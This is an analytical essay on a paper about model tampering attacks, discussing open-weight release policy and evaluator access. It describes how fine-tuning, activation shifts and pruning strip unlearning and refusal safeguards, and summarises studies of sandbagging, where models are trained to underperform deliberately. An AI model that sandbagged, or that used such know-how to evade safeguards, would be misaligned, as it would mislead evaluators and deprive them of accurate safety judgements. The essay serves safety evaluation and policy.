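# What Zora Che's model tampering paper implies for open-weight release and evaluator access

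## What the paper tested and what it found

A large language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learns during training on very large amounts of text. Some of what it learns is dangerous, such as knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. Developers may train the model to refuse certain requests. They may also attempt unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge while keeping the model's other abilities. Evaluators mostly test these safeguards with input-space attacks, which try to draw out the unwanted behaviour through the prompt alone.

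Nobody can try every prompt, and some attackers can do more to a model than prompt it. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) proposed a further kind of test. A model tampering attack tries to draw out unwanted behaviour by changing a model's weights or its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text. The usual way to change the weights is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further. The idea comes from safety engineering, where a building has to withstand several times its expected load. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, so a tampering test copies something a real attacker could do. With a closed model, whose weights stay with the developer, the hope is that tampering reveals behaviour that prompts nobody has found yet could also draw out.

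Zora Che, the lead author, is a PhD student at the University of Maryland. Che had earlier worked on watermarking, algorithmic fairness and the robustness of language models to attack, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. The paper came out of MATS, a research programme that pairs newer researchers with mentors in AI safety, where Che was a fellow. On the page where they released their models, Che and colleagues put asterisks beside the names of Che and Stephen Casper of MIT, which usually indicates joint first authorship. Casper described the paper as "led by Zora Che" in a talk, *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks* (2025).

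An early version, *Model Manipulation Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Unlearning*, appeared at a workshop of the 2024 NeurIPS machine learning conference. It had twelve authors and used five tampering attacks, while the later paper uses six. A preprint under the present title followed in February 2025, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the paper the same year. Three authors had joined by then: Robert Kirk and Yarin Gal from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, and Aidan Ewart from Haize Labs, a company that looks for weaknesses in AI models. The experiments also gained a private attack from each organisation. Che and colleagues softened one claim in the abstract, changing the preprint's statement that prompt-based evaluations "cannot evaluate" realistic risks from open-weight models to "cannot fully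 evaluate" in the journal version.

### The models and the attacks

Every model in the study is derived from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. For the main experiments, Che and colleagues tried to remove its knowledge of dual-use biology, which has both legitimate and harmful applications. They measured success with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of that knowledge. Random guessing would score about 0.25, and the original Llama scores 0.70.

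Che and colleagues used eight unlearning methods with quite different approaches. Representation rerouting, for instance, trains the model so that biology text sends its internal activations in unrelated directions. Erasure of Language Memory trains it to imitate a model with no knowledge of the subject. Tamper Attack Resistance, or TAR, trains the model against a simulated fine-tuning attacker. They saved eight snapshots during each method's training, which gave 64 models, and added one TAR model released by the method's developers, for a total of 65.

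Each model also got an unlearning score, which penalizes the loss of general ability along with the targeted biology knowledge. The score is the drop on WMDP-Bio minus the drop in general ability, divided by the gap between the original model's WMDP-Bio score and the score expected from guessing. A score of 1 would mean that the model did no better than guessing on WMDP-Bio and lost no general ability. General ability is a weighted average of three tests, with half the weight on one that requires long written answers and so detects loss of fluency. The best representation rerouting model's WMDP-Bio score fell by 0.44 and its general ability by about 0.01, so its unlearning score is (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or 0.96.

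The researchers then ran eleven attacks on each model. The five input-space attacks were one hand-written prompt and four automated searches for wording that raises the score. Two of the searches, GCG and AutoPrompt, use the model's weights to calculate which change of wording would help most. Che and colleagues also tried translation into other languages and very long prompts packed with examples, but left both out because they consistently failed.

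Two of the six tampering attacks shift the model's activations directly, one where the text enters and one deeper in. A third, pruning, deletes the weights that contribute least. The other three fine-tune the model. One of these, "benign" fine-tuning, uses general text unrelated to the forgotten subject. The other two train on biology papers, one adjusting all the weights and the other adjusting only a small add-on to them (a technique called LoRA).

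All eleven attacks had to be universal, meaning that one prompt or one change to the model had to work for every question. An attack tailored to a single question could simply make the model output the right letter, but an attack that raises the score across a whole test must be drawing on some knowledge in the model.

Che and colleagues also ran a smaller set of experiments on refusal. They attacked nine existing variants of the same Llama model with the same families of methods, and used an automatic grader to measure how far each complied with harmful requests. Developers had trained eight of the variants to refuse such requests, but the ninth was an "uncensored" model trained to comply with anything.

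### A lower bound, an estimate and a missing upper bound

The table gives the WMDP-Bio results that Che and colleagues report for the original model and for the best snapshot from each method.

| Method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Gradient Difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
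| Random Misdirection (RMU) | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Representation Noising | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| PullBack & proJect | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.85 |

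Representation rerouting has the highest unlearning score. It lowered the model's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26, about the level of guessing. The best of five prompt attacks raised accuracy only to 0.28, so an evaluator limited to prompts would have judged the unlearning successful. The best tampering attack raised it to 0.66, recovering 40 of the 44 points lost.

Suppose the evaluator wants to know the worst case, meaning the highest score that any prompt could get out of this model. One prompt reaches 0.28, so the worst case is at least 0.28. This lower bound will hold whatever anyone discovers later, but it doesn't show how much higher the worst case might be. More prompt-only testing can raise the lower bound, but it can never establish an upper bound.

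Nobody has an upper bound for this model, meaning a value that no prompt could exceed. The 0.66 from tampering with the weights isn't guaranteed to be one. Someone with unlimited freedom to change the weights could perhaps do at least as much as someone who can only write prompts, but Che and colleagues ran only a handful of short attacks, which may miss something a clever prompt would find.

The paper's results include counterexamples to any guarantee that tampering attacks will outperform prompt attacks. On the original Llama, the best prompt attack reached 0.75 and the best tampering attack 0.71. This case is arguably atypical, because the original model had no suppressed knowledge for tampering to recover, but it still rules out a guarantee. In the refusal experiments, the tampering attacks, which all used a single turn, generally did not exceed Cascade, Haize Labs' private multi-turn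 attack.

So the 0.66 is a conservative estimate of the worst case under prompting, meaning that it tends to overstate the danger but isn't guaranteed to. (One line in the paper's introduction gets this backwards, saying that fine-tuning is used to "over-estimate a model's robustness" when it should say vulnerability.) But 0.66 is only a lower bound on what someone with the weights could achieve, since longer or better fine-tuning might do more.

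### How well tampering stood in for unseen prompts

For each of the 65 unlearned models, Che and colleagues compared the better of two fine-tuning attacks with the best of the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning did as well or better on 64 models, so it gave a conservative estimate of how well the prompt attacks would do in all but one case.

The unlearning methods had not trained against those prompt attacks, so the attacks could stand in for unforeseen ones, but they were all well-known techniques. The UK institute's private attack was a harder test because only the authors connected with the institute knew how it worked. Fine-tuning did as well as or better than that attack on 60 of the 65 models. It fell short on five models, compared with one for the known attacks, and one would expect a change in that direction as an attack becomes less familiar. In the refusal experiments, fine-tuning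 beat the best of the five standard prompt attacks on every model except the uncensored one, or eight of nine.

The success of the milder tampering attacks (shifted activations, pruning and benign fine-tuning) rose and fell with that of the prompt attacks. Fine-tuning on biology papers gave high estimates of what prompts could recover, but it brought most models back to a similar level regardless of how vulnerable they were to prompts. In the table, for example, prompts recovered 8 points from the RMU model and 1 point from the Representation Noising model, while tampering recovered 31 and 36. An evaluator who ranked the two by their resistance to tampering would get their resistance to prompts the wrong way round. The correlations were weaker for the UK institute's attack, and only pruning and benign fine-tuning kept a clear one.

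Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering results help an evaluator who already has results from prompt attacks. They fitted linear regressions to predict how well the strongest prompt attack would do on a model, holding out all models made by one unlearning method at a time to test the predictions on an unfamiliar method. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between prediction and result rose modestly, from r = 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks to 0.83 when the mix could include tampering. They suspect that this understates the benefit, because results from the two strongest prompt attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, are closely correlated (0.88), so an evaluator who has run one can predict the other well. A new attack may be harder to predict from existing ones. This seems right, but it also means the experiment cannot show how much tampering would help when the attack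 is new. Tampering results did not consistently improve predictions of how well the average prompt attack would do.

Che and colleagues also applied principal component analysis to a grid of results from 65 models and 11 attacks. This method looks for a few underlying scores from which one could rebuild most of the grid. Three such scores accounted for 89% of the variation in attack success. Che and colleagues take this as a sign that different attacks exploit related mechanisms inside the model, which would explain why one kind of attack can be informative about another. The evidence is only suggestive. Five of the 11 attacks are prompt attacks whose results correlate with one another at between 0.78 and 0.97, so some compression was to be expected. The most important of the three components separates the two biology fine-tuning attacks from all the others, which fits with their being good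 for high estimates and poor for tracking.

### Whether fine-tuning reveals knowledge or teaches it

An unlearned model that scores 0.66 after training on biology papers may have recovered what it knew, or it may have just learned some biology. If it learned the biology from the papers, the score would be weak evidence of what was hidden in the model beforehand, and the comparison with prompt attacks would be unfair because they don't train the model on biology. This objection has some merit because part of the fine-tuning used papers on the hazardous topics themselves, and the "best tampering attack" column does not separate those runs from the rest.

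The best evidence that fine-tuning didn't simply teach the models the answers is the shortest run, in which a single training step on non-hazardous biology papers raised the WMDP-Bio score by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods. Casper credits Che with noticing that one step could be enough. One small update on text that leaves out the dangerous material seems unlikely to teach a model the answers to a quarter of a specialist test. It is much more likely that the answers were still in the weights and unlearning had blocked access to them.

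Two other results support the same conclusion. Pruning cannot teach a model anything because it only removes weights, yet its success correlated with that of the prompt attacks. The best tampering attack on the original Llama raised its score only from 0.70 to 0.71, and the attacks did not take the unlearned models noticeably past Llama's original level. This second result does not rule out re-teaching, since a model that had lost the material could relearn it up to the old level. But the single step makes re-teaching an unlikely explanation for most of the recovery, at least for those six methods.

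Speed matters for another reason. Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning recovered more than 30 points from every method that left the model generally usable. TAR alone held out, at 0.36 after the best attack, but it had wrecked the model's fluency in the process, hence its unlearning score of 0.09. Fine-tuning was cheap as well. The two searches that use the model's weights needed thousands of passes through the model to find a good prompt, and the fine-tuning runs needed 50 at the very most. (Passes are a rough measure, as Che and colleagues note, because the length of the text varies.)

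### Where the evidence is thin

All of these experiments used one small model and its descendants. Che and colleagues chose to study one model in depth instead of testing many, and they acknowledge that other models may behave differently. The experiments don't show whether the 64 out of 65 result would hold for a model many times larger, or for one whose developers had kept the dangerous material out of the training data, leaving less to recover.

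The 65 models also aren't independent, since 64 of them are snapshots from eight training processes, and consecutive snapshots of one process have a great deal in common. The count of 64 successes is therefore closer to eight or nine independent trials than to 65. It also gives a snapshot from early in training, when little unlearning had taken place, the same weight as a finished model. Che and colleagues acknowledge the dependence. They report p-values with their correlations but tell readers to use them for "geometric intuition" and attach no formal hypothesis test to them.

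Che and colleagues conclude that tampering can be informative about new attacks without necessarily being informative about new tasks. They compared WMDP-Bio with the UK institute's own test of dual-use biology, and scores on the two correlate at 0.64. After they accounted for that overlap, the gains that tampering produced on WMDP-Bio predicted little about results on the institute's test, with pruning and benign fine-tuning again the partial exceptions. This limits what evaluators can infer from tampering, because the dangers they want to assess seldom take the form of a multiple-choice test.

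The refusal experiments covered only nine models, too few to support strong conclusions. Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and that of the five standard prompt attacks. Tampering success did correlate with the success of the Cascade attack, but the sample was the same nine models. Most of the paper's evidence on prediction therefore comes from unlearning, which is a less common safeguard than training a model to refuse.

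Some of the paper's details are inconsistent. According to the main text and abstract, every fine-tuning run finished within 16 steps, but an appendix table lists four of the nine runs against the unlearned models at 25 or 50 steps (the workshop version gave the figure as 50). This doesn't affect the single-step result, but it might affect the "best tampering attack" column, since Che and colleagues do not identify the run behind each entry. The results for TAR also differ slightly, with the table implying that the best attack gained 8 points and the text reporting a gain of more than 10 from one fine-tuning run.

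## Why an open-weight risk assessment should include fine-tuning

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can switch off any content filters that came with the model, train it further and share the altered copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. It also reports that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

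The developer also cannot withdraw an open-weight model once it is released. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August. People were downloading that model more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. So only tests run before an open-weight release can change what the public gets.

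An open-weight risk assessment needs fine-tuning tests as well as prompt tests, because safeguards that hold up against prompts can fail after a slight change to the weights. Che and colleagues showed this for unlearning in one small model. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) showed that tampering also easily removes refusals across a wider set of models. They ran nine tampering attacks on each of 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, and scored compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 1. Because a model wrecked by tampering is little use to an attacker, they counted only attacks after which the model kept at least nine tenths of its score on a general knowledge test. Every model scored above 0.74 for compliance under at least one of these attacks, including five to which researchers had added extra defences. Larger models did no better. Under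 one fine-tuning attack, Llama-3-70B scored 0.93 and Llama-3-8B scored 0.83.

A risk assessment that covers only the model as released leaves out the versions that matter most, because users can modify the model in many ways and someone with bad intentions will want the most dangerous version they can get. That person doesn't need the skill to make it, since a capable team can remove the safeguards once and upload the result for everyone else.

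Che and colleagues treat this conclusion as close to obvious, but point out in a footnote that developers have not always acted on it. Meta's published accounts of its safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not report any tampering attacks. (Meta may have run some without reporting them.)

### What OpenAI found when it fine-tuned gpt-oss

OpenAI adversarially fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b before releasing it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) assumes an attacker who has technical skill, good training infrastructure and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI simulated this attacker with its own training methods. It rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought the refusal rate close to zero without harming the model's general abilities. It also trained one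 version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another to be as capable as possible at hacking.

One of the biology tests shows why fine-tuning was worth doing. It asks long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score roughly 20%. The model as released scored zero because it refused to answer, but the fine-tuned version beat the experts. An evaluator who only questioned the released model would have learned that it refuses, but not what it could do once someone had trained the refusals away.

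The other results were more reassuring. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below the "High" level in its safety policy, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On four more tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 (an existing open-weight model) with browsing.

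Training gpt-oss for hacking made hardly any difference. Scores on professional-level exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no model, including o3, completed a simulated network attack without hints. The training had no refusals to remove because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly.

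Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release would add little to existing risks, and their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to go ahead. A fine-tuning test can therefore support a release as well as block one.

It is unclear how far to trust the reassurance. Wallace and colleagues tried to find "the ceiling for adversarial misuse", but they list several reasons they may have underestimated it. Their training sets were small, their tools were basic, and they did not try putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. Nobody knows which of these errors is larger.

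Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of the most downloaded 2025 model family from each of ten organisations, and only OpenAI's mentioned tampering tests. They knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had published adversarial fine-tuning tests from before release. They note that developers may have run tests they didn't document. Their survey stops in October 2025, so it doesn't cover GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1, Mistral Large 4 or Amazon's Ergo, which came out later.

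### A proposed condition of release

At least one developer of open-weight models, Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, has since endorsed adversarial fine-tuning as a requirement for release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written on behalf of Z.AI and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, cites Che and colleagues and states that fine-tuning a model adversarially to find its worst case "should be treated as a necessary step for open-weight release". The framework sorts models into three zones. A model qualifies for full release only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the model and any versions that someone might maliciously fine-tune. The framework recommends restricted or staged release in the middle zone and suspending release in the worst one.

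This goes further than the paper they cite. Che and colleagues argue that a realistic assessment of an open-weight model needs tampering attacks, but they set no conditions for release and say it is not yet clear how to turn evaluation results into recommendations. The stronger position needs the further premise that nobody should release a frontier model without a realistic assessment. That premise seems reasonable when the release is irreversible, but it is a judgement about acceptable risk, which experiments on Llama-3-8B cannot establish.

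Tse and colleagues also misstate a result. They write that tampering simulations "provide tighter upper bounds" on worst-case behaviour, again citing Che and colleagues. Che's paper offers conservative estimates of what prompts could draw out, and even those were too low for a few models. The mistake matters more with open weights, because a better-equipped attacker may get further than the developer's own tampering did, so a low score doesn't prove that the model is safe.

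The framework treats thresholds more carefully than OpenAI's comparison with o3 does. OpenAI can monitor how people use o3 and can withdraw it, but it can do neither with gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues therefore argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one. By that standard, gpt-oss could cross a threshold that o3 does not, even if it is no more capable than o3.

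Z.AI's practice is harder to judge. In Casper and colleagues' survey, the documentation for its earlier GLM-4.5 did not mention tampering tests. In 2026, the company released GLM-5.3 in stages, citing dual-use risks. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, then more people got access through an interface, and Z.AI published the full weights only after it had completed its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues present this release as an example but do not specify whether anyone fine-tuned the model before the weights were published. A staged release allows time for a fine-tuning test but can't replace it, because watching people prompt a model reveals little about what it could do after they fine-tuned it.

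Other developers have described their approach in more general terms. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), published after the company released its Inkling models, recommends robust safety testing and staged releases, with developers choosing "the most open option the evidence supports". When Amazon (2026) released Ergo on 1 December, it told customers they could customise the model with their own data. Fine-tuned versions of Ergo are therefore part of the product, so it would be odd for an assessment to ignore them.

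### Marginal risk

A critic could accept everything so far and still say that fine-tuning tests measure the wrong thing. People looking for dangerous knowledge already have textbooks, search engines and earlier open-weight models. If a new model, even after the best fine-tuning, offers them nothing they couldn't get just as easily elsewhere, then withholding it prevents no harm. The public would also lose a good deal, since open weights let outside researchers study a model closely and let users run it on their own machines with private data. On this view, an assessment should measure marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) is the usual reference for this approach. Casper and colleagues cite it when conceding that it is unclear how much risk open-weight models will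 add compared with closed ones.

I think the critic is right about how to read a result and wrong if the conclusion is that developers can skip the test.

The marginal risk of an open-weight model is the difference between what attackers could do with it and what they can do already. When the alternative is another open-weight model, both depend on fine-tuning. If Wallace and colleagues had compared only the released models, gpt-oss would have scored zero on the threat-creation questions and appeared to add no risk.

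Comparing each release only with earlier ones can also hide a cumulative rise in risk. Suppose every new open-weight model scores two points higher on some test of dangerous ability than the best one already available. Each developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, yet after ten releases attackers have gained twenty points, and nobody can withdraw any of those models. Wallace and colleagues caution, about their own result, that developers should also look at absolute risk, because a series of releases could otherwise reach high or critical levels without any one of them making a clear jump. Tse and colleagues agree, and want developers to review periodically whether the trend calls for a different threshold.

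An open-weight model can soon overtake a closed model that recently served as a baseline. On Amazon's own tests of software work, the open-weight model Ergo scored 65, ahead of two closed models from the previous generation, GPT-5.5 (55) and Opus 4.8 (41). These tests don't measure dangerous abilities.

The accumulation argument also has a weakness, because a developer who withholds a model for crossing an absolute threshold achieves little if a competitor releases a similar one a month later. Absolute thresholds work only if most capable developers observe them, whereas a single company can act on a marginal-risk analysis alone.

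### How much testing is proportionate

Fine-tuning tests cost money, and most open-weight models are far from the frontier. *Open Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov et al., 2026) called for proportionate testing. Tse and colleagues, who cite that paper for the need to design evaluations specifically for open weights, restrict their framework to models at or near the frontier and scale the effort to how each compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them would get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, one that matches them would get standardised tests, and one well below them would get a simplified evaluation.

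Deciding how thoroughly to test a model is somewhat circular, because the decision depends on how capable the model is, and fine-tuning can change that. Starting with a cheap test may solve this problem. Che and colleagues' fine-tuning runs were very short and cost a tiny fraction of the millions of dollars available to the attacker OpenAI imagined. Most of the improvement that Wallace and colleagues saw in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, so a much simpler test might have found most of it. It would make sense to run a cheap test on every capable release and save expensive ones for models that come close to a threshold. If a model had gone through unlearning, however, removing refusals would not be enough, because the evaluator would also need to find out whether the missing knowledge comes back.

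### Whether sturdier safeguards would change the answer

Safeguards added after a model's main training are still far too easy to remove for the released model to be a good guide to what users could make from it. If they were hard to remove, the case for fine-tuning tests would be weaker. Hossain and colleagues applied seven published defences to three models and attacked the defended models. Four of the defences left the average score under malicious attack within 0.04 of the undefended score on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others ruined the Llama models' general knowledge, and the average still reached 0.70 or more. TAR, which resisted attack in Che and colleagues' experiments but made the model less fluent, lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

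Defences can look much better when tested against a weak attack. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to a short run with very little harmful data, and tuned a defence called Booster against that attack, the score on Qwen3-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every configuration they tried ended at 0.82 or higher. Casper and colleagues describe the same pattern across the field, where the inventors of a defence often report that it resists adversarial fine-tuning on thousands of examples or more, while independent testers have found that the best defences last for several hundred steps.

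Filtering the training data is more promising, because fine-tuning can't reactivate knowledge that a model never had. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats before training. The models withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning on the subject and were more than ten times as resistant as models with safeguards added afterwards. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training. Hossain and colleagues tested only safeguards based on refusal, so their bleak results aren't evidence against filtering.

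Filtering training data doesn't always work, though. OpenAI roughly halved the biology-related material in several of the datasets for gpt-oss, and the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data wasn't reduced in this way. Casper and colleagues also point out that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, in which case an attacker's main obstacle would be finding suitable data.

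A developer has to try training the knowledge back in to tell which kind of filter it has built, so the stronger safeguard still needs the fine-tuning test. It may also need a second test. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could answer questions about biological threats effectively when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the answers. An attacker may find that easier than fine-tuning, so an evaluator should try both.

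## Whether testing a closed model requires more than prompts

Most users of a closed model can only send it prompts, so it is less obvious why an evaluator would need to do more. Che and colleagues write that tampering attacks can help make evaluations more rigorous "even for models deployed as black boxes", meaning models whose users see only the outputs. Their discussion section doesn't ask developers to give outside evaluators the weights, but others have drawn that kind of conclusion. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, cite Che's paper when they argue that evaluators with access to a model's internals can find dangerous capabilities that prompts miss entirely.

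Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

- Evaluators want to know the worst a model could do.
- Prompts give only a lower bound on that.
- Fine-tuning usually does at least as well as prompt attacks the evaluator has not seen.
- This holds for frontier models.
- Only someone with deeper access than prompting can run the test.

If all five are true, an evaluator who can only write prompts will tend to underestimate the danger.

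### How well the premises hold up

Whether the worst case matters depends on the audit's purpose. Auditors checking a hiring tool for bias want to know how it treats applicants in general. If they are checking whether a model could help build a biological weapon, they have good reason to care about the worst case, because one successful attacker may be enough.

Testing a model with prompts can only give a lower bound on how badly it can behave, because no evaluator can try every prompt. Che and colleagues point out that there are more possible prompts of just 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) than particles in the known universe.

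For unlearning, there is good evidence that fine-tuning matches unseen prompt attacks. It matched known attacks on 64 of 65 models and a private attack on 60 of 65. The evidence is weaker for refusal training, where tampering generally did not exceed the multi-turn Cascade attack. Users of a closed chatbot can have long conversations with it, so an evaluator would need multi-turn prompt attacks as well as fine-tuning.

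The argument is weakest where it extends these results to frontier models. Che and colleagues tested one family of models with 8 billion parameters (individual weights), whereas frontier models are growing beyond trillions of parameters, according to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a paper on confidential testing. Two other studies cover more models but examine a different problem, sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could. Researchers imitate this by training a model to do badly unless the prompt contains a password.

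*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) built two models that deliberately underperform from the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3. Every attempt to raise the scores of one of them by prompting failed. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in both. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) tested a method that alters a model's activations on eleven locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters from three model families. The method recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and honest performance, about as much as fine-tuning did.

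These results make it more plausible that fine-tuning also uncovers hidden abilities in larger models. But the researchers had locked the test models themselves, and Taylor and colleagues warn that such models may be easier to unlock than ones that underperform for other reasons. Neither study tested whether fine-tuning predicts the success of new prompt attacks. A frontier developer could provide much of the missing evidence by repeating Che's comparison on its own models.

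### Four ways to run the test

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes three main levels of access to a model: black-box (outputs only), grey-box (some internals) and white-box (everything, including the weights). It adds "de facto white-box" access, where an auditor can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its weights. The paper reserves fine-tuning for white-box and de facto white-box access, whereas Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues classify fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data as grey-box.

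These labels describe what an evaluator can do, but a developer will also care where the weights are and who controls them. The table shows how many of Che's eleven attacks an evaluator could run with prompts alone and under four other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Prompt attacks (of 5) | Tampering attacks (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 2 | None |
| Evaluator holds the weights | 5 | 6 |
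| Evaluator works on the developer's premises | Up to 5 | Up to 6, if the developer lets the evaluator run code on the model |
| Evaluator fine-tunes through an interface | 2, or 3 if the interface shows word probabilities | The 3 fine-tuning attacks, or 2 if the service cannot adjust all the weights |
| Developer runs the test under observation | Up to 5 | Up to 6, at the developer's discretion |

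Of the attacks in the first row, only the hand-written prompt and one automated search work from outputs alone. Another search needs the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and GCG and AutoPrompt, the two most effective, need the weights. An evaluator limited to prompts could still develop an attack on an open-weight model and try it on the closed one. Casper, Kolt and colleagues report that this approach produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2.

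Holding the weights gives an evaluator the most freedom, but each extra copy is another that could be stolen. Working on the developer's premises avoids the extra copy. Casper, Kolt and colleagues compare this arrangement to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue that visits allow stronger physical security than remote work, though visitors may come across more trade secrets. Working on site also doesn't guarantee access to the model. Outside investigators who spent six days at OpenAI in 2026 could not query the model at the centre of their inquiry.

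A fine-tuning interface would permit fewer attacks than access to the weights, but these include the two most useful. Fine-tuning on biology papers gave Che's conservative estimates, and benign fine-tuning better tracked vulnerability to prompts. An evaluator could run both without seeing the weights if the developer turned off any filters on the training data.

A more flexible interface could offer de facto white-box access, though Casper, Kolt and colleagues say that how to make one both secure and flexible is an unsolved problem. *Double Blind Evals* describes a related approach that uses secure hardware. Benchmark developers tested a proprietary frontier model without receiving its weights or revealing their questions to its developer. The method has not yet been extended to the clusters of machines that the largest models need.

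Having the developer run the test exposes the fewest secrets, but a half-hearted attack will make the model look safe. Even an honest developer could choose the wrong training data. Taylor and colleagues found that one demonstration of the right task unlocked their models, while training them to stop refusing had no effect. The evaluator should therefore choose the data and the amount of training, and score the resulting model on questions the developer has not seen.

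So the last premise is true, but it supports asking for fine-tuning access more than asking for the weights. A less demanding option is to prompt earlier snapshots of a model, or versions without refusal training, which Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues count as black-box access. Anyone who could prompt Che's original Llama would have seen it score 0.70 on WMDP-Bio and learned without tampering that it knew the material. This works only if the developer supplies the right version, and it won't expose a model that was already underperforming before the safeguards were added.

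### The risk of false alarms

Suppose a closed model had the same results as Che's best representation rerouting model, which reached 0.28 under prompt attacks and 0.66 under tampering. Its users cannot fine-tune away the safeguard, so unless someone finds a much better prompt, they will not get results close to 0.66. In that case, an evaluator who reports 0.66 as the deployed risk overstates it, and the developer might withhold a useful model as a result.

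Tampering brought most of Che's unlearned models back to a similar level of capability. An evaluator who relied on the tampering score alone would therefore give developers almost no credit for safeguards that may work well against prompts, the only attack available to users of a closed model.

Fine-tuning can also raise a score even when a model has no hidden ability. Taylor and colleagues trained an ordinary model on one demonstration, and its score on a science test rose by 10 points. One of their password-locked models gained 35 points on a hacking test, although the password had revealed only 13 points of hidden ability. A model damaged by tampering can also look dangerous on compliance scores alone, so Hossain and colleagues did not count attacks that ruined general ability.

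This objection also has a legal side. Cen and Alur (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024) argue that auditors should get at least black-box access, partly because evidence from it is definitively attributable to the system under audit. A developer could reasonably object that a fine-tuned copy is a different system. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is sometimes insufficient, but they think full access to the whole development process is often unnecessary.

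Che and colleagues defend the test by analogy with safety engineering. Engineers build in a margin because they may have misjudged the load or the materials, and evaluators are at least as unsure about which prompts people will discover. This is a good reason to run the test, but it doesn't explain how to interpret the result. An engineer can say that a beam holds three times its expected load because both loads are in the same units. Nobody knows how to convert steps of fine-tuning into future progress in prompting, and Che and colleagues do not propose an acceptable gap between the fine-tuning and prompting scores.

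A low score after a serious attempt at fine-tuning is therefore more informative than a high one, because it is good evidence that prompts won't recover much either. A high score is a reason to search harder for prompts and to check how much the deployed system depends on other defences, such as filters.

The false-alarm objection also holds only if nobody steals the weights. A thief could do anything the user of an open-weight model can, and the 0.66 would then be a lower bound on the danger. How much this matters depends on the likelihood of theft, which tampering experiments don't measure. An evaluator could report the prompt result as evidence about the risk from current users and the fine-tuning result as evidence about the risk from a leak.

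The objection mostly fails where a developer sells fine-tuning as a service, because customers can change the model. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes how its researchers used OpenAI's service to make harmful versions of GPT models that evaded existing defences. A provider can still inspect training data and close accounts, so evaluators should test the service both as customers receive it and with the filters off.

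### The wider case for access

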